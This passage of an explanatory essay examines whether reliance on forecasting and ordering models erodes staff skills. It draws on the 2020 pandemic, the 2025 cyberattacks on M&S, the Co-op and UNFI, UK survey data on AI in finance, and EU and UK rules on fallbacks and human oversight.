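| Ordered by hand throughout | 20% | 38% | +18 points |

The buyers at the automated center did much worse in 2020, but so did the buyers who had never stopped ordering. If the centers were otherwise alike, 18 of the 25 points reflect the pandemic and only seven reflect lost skill. An observer who saw only the 45 percent could not separate the pandemic's effect from the loss of skill, or tell whether these buyers had ever been good at ordering.

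Existing evidence from 2020 does not separate a loss of skill from other causes of poor decisions. The online grocer's managers ordered worse than a simple formula would have. That would be equally consistent with managers who had lost skill, had never been good at setting safety stock, or were short of time. The grocer's records from before the pandemic don't show which explanation is right, because the managers were already working with the software's recommendations.

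Comparisons between firms are also weak evidence that relying on models erodes skill. Stitch Fix and Amazon differed in how much their staff still practised making decisions themselves, but also in what they sold and how many products they handled. Firms also choose what to automate, and if they start with the decisions their staff make worst, those staff will look deskilled in a crisis even if their skills have not declined.

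Success in 2020 is not evidence against the erosion of skills either. Airline analysts were able to go back to forecasting by hand, but nobody has shown whether they did it as well as they would have ten years earlier. Where automation was only a few years old, most of the people who had once done the work might still have been there, so even a careful study that spring could have found little sign of a loss that takes a decade to develop.

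A firm can start measuring now whether its own staff are losing the ability to work without a model. If the wholesaler keeps its buyers' practice orders, it could see whether their unaided work in normal conditions gets worse from year to year, and whether new buyers ever become as good as those who learned before the firm had the model.

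## Whether the same fallback would be available now

Firms can still go back to working by hand. Three large food companies did so in 2025 after cyberattacks, and all three kept supplying customers, though at a high cost to themselves. It is hard to tell how much of that cost reflects lost human skill, because the attacks took away records and ordering tools as well as forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own results and their executives' testimony.

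### Why 2020 was a mild test

In 2020 the models went wrong, but the systems around them kept running. A planner who distrusted a forecast of 175 packs could still look up the previous day's sales, type in 400 and send the order to the supplier electronically.

The 2020 shock also hit competitors. A grocer that ran out of toilet paper lost fewer customers than it would have in a normal month, because nearby shops had none either. When only one firm's systems fail, its customers can go elsewhere the same day, but its suppliers are still working normally and can help.

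Many staff probably remembered earlier methods too, though nobody counted how many did. At the 15 percent annual turnover in the earlier example, only 38 percent of a team that ordered by hand in spring 2020 would still be there in spring 2026.

### Three companies that had to work by hand

The companies were Marks & Spencer (M&S), which sells food and clothing in Britain; the Co-op, a British grocer that also runs funeral and legal services; and UNFI, an American grocery wholesaler. Each shut down some of its systems to contain the attack. The table draws on M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025), the BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales* (2025), Co-op News' *Co-op Group says cyber attack cost £206m in lost sales* and Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025).

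| | M&S | Co-op | UNFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption began | April 2025 | Late April to early May 2025 | June 2025 |
| Manual ordering | No end date published | About two weeks | Under three weeks |
| Sales | Food up 7.8%, clothing and home down 16.4% | £206m lost | $350m to $400m lost |
| Effect on profit | £324m, before £100m of insurance | £120m expected over the full year | $65m to $75m in costs |

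M&S published the clearest figures on the cost of manual ordering. After it disconnected its warehouse systems, staff had to forecast, order and restock by hand. Some shelves were empty at first, but by May 15 the company said food was reaching its stores in normal volumes (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The bigger problem in food was waste. Staff were sending products to stores without the systems that normally limit waste and stock losses, and the food business's operating margin fell from 5.1 to 2.0 percent of sales. In the transcript in MarketBeat's *Marks and Spencer Group H1 25/26 Earnings Report* (2025), the finance chief, Alison Dolan, put the damage to food profits at £127 million, or nearly 3 percent of food sales in that half-year. This was about £30 million more than M&S had expected in May, because the systems took longer to restore. Manual restocking must therefore have continued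 well after the shelves were full again.

Some of the waste was deliberate, because M&S chose to keep shelves full and protect its suppliers, a choice its chief executive defended to investors. Greencore, which makes sandwiches for M&S, went back to pen and paper and no longer had detailed forecasts. According to the BBC's *M&S supplier resorts to pen and paper after cyber attack* (2025), Greencore increased deliveries by a fifth before a holiday weekend to make sure there was more than enough.

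Oversupply on that scale can quickly wipe out a grocer's profit. Suppose a shop can sell 100 sandwiches at £4 each, and pays £2.50 for each one. If it receives 120 and throws away 20, the waste costs it £50, or 12.5 percent of its £400 in sales, which is more than twice M&S's usual margin. If it receives only 80, 20 customers go without. Buyers who cannot tell whether a shop will sell 90 or 110 may reasonably send 120, so the waste at M&S does not prove that its staff were bad at estimating sales.

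Clothing and home accounted for about £200 million of the damage. Much of this came from the website, where M&S took no orders for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). Better buyers could not have recovered those sales. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) attribute the year's fall in clothing and home profit, from £478.0 million to £213.4 million, to marking down and clearing seasonal stock left over from the incident, mainly in the second half.

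The Co-op relied on its emergency plans for food ordering for about two weeks, and its depots went back to manual work. Supplies ran short, so managers gave priority to "lifeline" stores, such as those on Scottish islands where customers have no other shop nearby. People were useful here because they knew that an empty shelf does more harm in some places than in others, which a sales forecast leaves out.

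Problems with ordering may not account for all of the £206 million in lost sales. The BBC reported payment problems as well as shortages, although the Co-op's executives told members of Parliament that the attack had not affected its payment systems.

UNFI announced its cyberattack on June 9 and was using manual workarounds that week. By June 26 it had restored electronic ordering (UNFI, 2025). Some grocery stores tracked deliveries with pen and paper during the disruption (The Record, 2025). UNFI put the cost of extra labor, spoilage and inefficiency from manual work at $20 million, less than a third of its total costs from the attack. A wholesaler's customers decide much of what it ships, so UNFI's staff probably spent more time taking and filling orders than judging demand. By July, the share of each order that UNFI could fill was close to normal again, according to Progressive Grocer's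 *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack* (2025).

### What staff and managers said about the old methods

Greencore's chief executive, Dalton Philips, compared the situation to "how it was 25 years ago" and thought it worked well. Archie Norman, the chairman of M&S, told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that shop staff had to work extra hours and in ways they had not used for 30 years. If he was right about the 30 years, few of them can have worked that way before.

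M&S had also finished introducing a new forecasting, ordering and allocation system for food in the financial year that ended just before the attack. Its staff may well have remembered the previous system, but that would not have helped them much to do the work on paper.

Accounts conflict on how well M&S had prepared. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Marks and Spencer lacked business continuity plan amid ongoing cyber attack chaos* reports that an unnamed insider told Sky News the company had no continuity plan for a cyberattack. Norman said that M&S had run simulations the year before, but that they were nothing like the real event. Both could be right, because an exercise for executives can settle who makes decisions in a crisis without testing whether a depot can work out a store's order on paper.

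The Co-op had paper-based backups. When the chair of the Business and Trade Sub-Committee asked whether they had been ready, the Co-op's general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, replied that the important thing was how often a firm tests them. He said the most useful preparation had been deciding in advance how people would make decisions under pressure.

Buyers and planners are missing from these accounts. The M&S shop workers who spoke to the BBC were worried about their pay, and one in Wales complained of instructions that changed hourly. Nobody seems to have asked the people who set the food orders how they did it, or whether they had done it before.

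### Why the damage does not measure lost judgment

After the 2025 attacks, unlike in the pandemic, M&S customers presumably wanted much the same sandwiches as the week before, but the company had lost many of the tools for supplying them. Its forecasting model would probably still have worked well if staff had been able to use it.

A buyer with a printout of last week's sales could have ordered fairly well by repeating those quantities, but without any records even a buyer with 30 years' experience would not know how many packs of chicken were left in Swansea. More practice at manual ordering would therefore have saved only part of the £127 million. A retailer that lost its forecasting model but kept its stock records and order screens would probably lose much less, at least while demand was normal.

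The two shocks together would be worse than either alone. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, described a scenario that Lord Sedwill had put to MPs, in which attackers disable several retailers at once while rumors of shortages spread on social media. Staff would then face panic buying without records, and customers could not simply switch to another shop. Norman knew of no place where the government and companies rehearse such an event together.

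### Pen and paper or a second system

M&S and the Co-op drew different conclusions from their attacks. Nick Folland, general counsel of M&S, advised other companies to make sure they could run on pen and paper. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital information officer, called reliance on pen and paper "unsustainable" and wanted essential services to have a backup system cut off from the main network.

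The number of decisions involved supports Elsey's view. M&S has about 1,000 stores, and a food industry veteran quoted by the BBC mentioned a range of 7,000 products. That would make seven million combinations of store and product if every store sold everything, though few do. People can't consider each combination every day, so manual allocation at that scale has to follow broad rules, such as sending each store what it received last week.

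Folland's approach is cheaper. Norman thought that banks might have three times the cloud capacity they need, so that payments never stop, and said that a retailer could not afford as much. But instead of duplicating everything, a retailer could save each store's recent sales and orders every night outside its main network, along with a simple program that repeats or scales them. Staff could then correct the totals for a holiday or a heat wave.

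A backup system is also less useful against the kind of failure that happened in 2020. A second forecasting model trained on the same years of sales will probably underestimate panic buying too. It can take over when the first model is unavailable, but when customers suddenly change their habits, someone still has to notice that both forecasts are wrong. Although a firm that replaces its planners with a second model would be better prepared for an attack like those of 2025, it would be less prepared for another shock like the one in 2020.

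### How automated ordering works on an ordinary night

The Co-op's undated notice to suppliers, *Forecasting & ORdering*, shows how little time people may have to step in. One Saturday night, sales figures from Co-op stores failed to reach the ordering software. The software therefore counted goods already sold as still in stock and ordered too little.

For example, a store that wants 100 packs of fresh pasta and has 35 left should order 65. If the sales of another 25 are missing, the records show 60 in stock and the software orders 40. Across the Co-op's fresh food suppliers, that Sunday's orders were on average 23.6 percent lower than usual.

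Engineers had fixed the fault by 6 a.m., but the orders had already gone out. The company considered generating them again but decided that suppliers would get them too late, so it kept the low orders. On Monday the software compensated by ordering 21.6 percent more than on a normal Monday.

People made one decision about the whole batch, which may have been the right one. They do not seem to have set any quantities by hand, and with fresh food there would hardly have been time to do so. A firm in this position could have excellent buyers and still depend on its software every night, unless it had a simple set of orders ready to send.

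The Co-op and M&S are only two retailers, and neither says how often people change its orders. M&S says it uses AI "selectively", including for pricing and reducing waste, so a company that automates ordering may still leave other decisions to its staff.

### AI in British finance in 2026

The evidence for British finance is more systematic. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of AI in October 2026. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 86 percent of respondents use AI, up from 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022.

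The rise may be partly due to a change in who answered the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024. It adds that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms, out of 196 respondents, that completed the full survey.

People still nominally make most of the important decisions that involve AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of steps toward a goal. Four in five firms had deployed agents, but mostly to make recommendations that a person then accepted or rejected. Only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting future plans, fewer than one in ten expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

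These figures are weak evidence about credit scoring and fraud detection, where older kinds of model were already making decisions without a person before 2020. The 2024 survey covered AI more broadly. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2 percent were fully autonomous. These percentages are shares of uses, not of decisions. A bank might have 49 AI systems that only advise staff and one that approves or blocks a million card payments a day. That one system would be 2 percent of the total but would make nearly all the decisions.

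Someone who approves recommendations may not be able to decide without them. Stitch Fix's stylists probably could, while AccComp's accountants could not, but both groups' decisions would count as human in the survey. In 2024, nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood their systems, which suggests that some reviewers had little basis for disagreeing with the recommendations.

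Some firms already doubt that human review can continue in its present form. Participants at Bank of England meetings in late 2025 said that AI agents challenged the idea of keeping a person involved in each decision (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. These measures might help firms catch a bad model sooner, but they would not give anyone practice at doing the model's work.

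### When the model belongs to a supplier

Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, and 53 percent of those that firms considered most important. A firm can therefore lose a model that is working well, because the supplier changes it, withdraws it or has an outage.

The firm could then use another supplier's model, give the work to its staff or stop the activity. The easiest option probably depends on the task. If a bank uses a general-purpose language model to summarize customers' complaints, it may be able to switch to a competing model with the same instructions after some testing, and staff can read urgent complaints in the meantime. Replacing a credit model is harder, because the bank has to check that the new scores predict default among its own customers. Until it has done so, it might use an older scorecard, send applications to underwriters or refuse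 new borrowers.

Few firms seem well prepared to switch. Many described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. As with the Co-op's paper backups, a firm can't know how well an untested exit plan works until it needs it.

The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54 percent of the relationships that firms reported. If one of these suppliers failed, many competitors would be in trouble at the same time, as in 2020. A bank would be less likely to lose customers to its rivals, but it would compete with them for the same replacement models and experienced temporary staff.

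### What the rules require

The rules that come closest to requiring a fallback are a British supervisor's expectations for banks, an EU law on the computer systems of financial firms, and the EU's AI Act, which covers many industries. None of them expressly requires a firm to show that its staff can run a process without its model.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's Supervisory Statement 1/23 took effect on May 17, 2024. It covers British banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The statement sets out the supervisor's expectations, not binding rules. Its fifth principle is that firms should have procedures for models that perform badly, including adjusting a model's results or restricting its use. Overlays like those of 2020 are thus part of normal risk management and subject to independent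 review. A bank could meet this expectation by adding a margin to its model's estimates, without anyone making the estimates by hand.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can disregard or override its output, or stop it. Article 26 requires the lender that uses it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 15 requires the system to be robust, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this.

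These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products. Ordinary stock ordering is not on the high-risk list.

Even when the duties apply, a firm that can stop a model may not have enough staff to do the model's work. A lender that receives 5,000 applications a day might have two trained employees who understand its scoring system and can switch it off. The lender could meet the oversight requirement and still have to stop lending once the system was off, because two people cannot assess 5,000 applications a day.

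The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closer to requiring a working fallback. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 17, 2025. These firms, with some exceptions for very small ones, must test the continuity plans for their computer systems at least once a year. If a supplier's technology supports an important function, they also need a sufficiently tested exit plan and must identify alternatives. But the alternative can be another supplier or a backup system, so a bank can pass its tests without anyone processing a loan by hand.

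In Britain, the FCA published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), firms should stress-test their AI, keep fallback options and know how far they rely on a single model. Each firm can choose whether its fallback is a person, a simple rule or another model.
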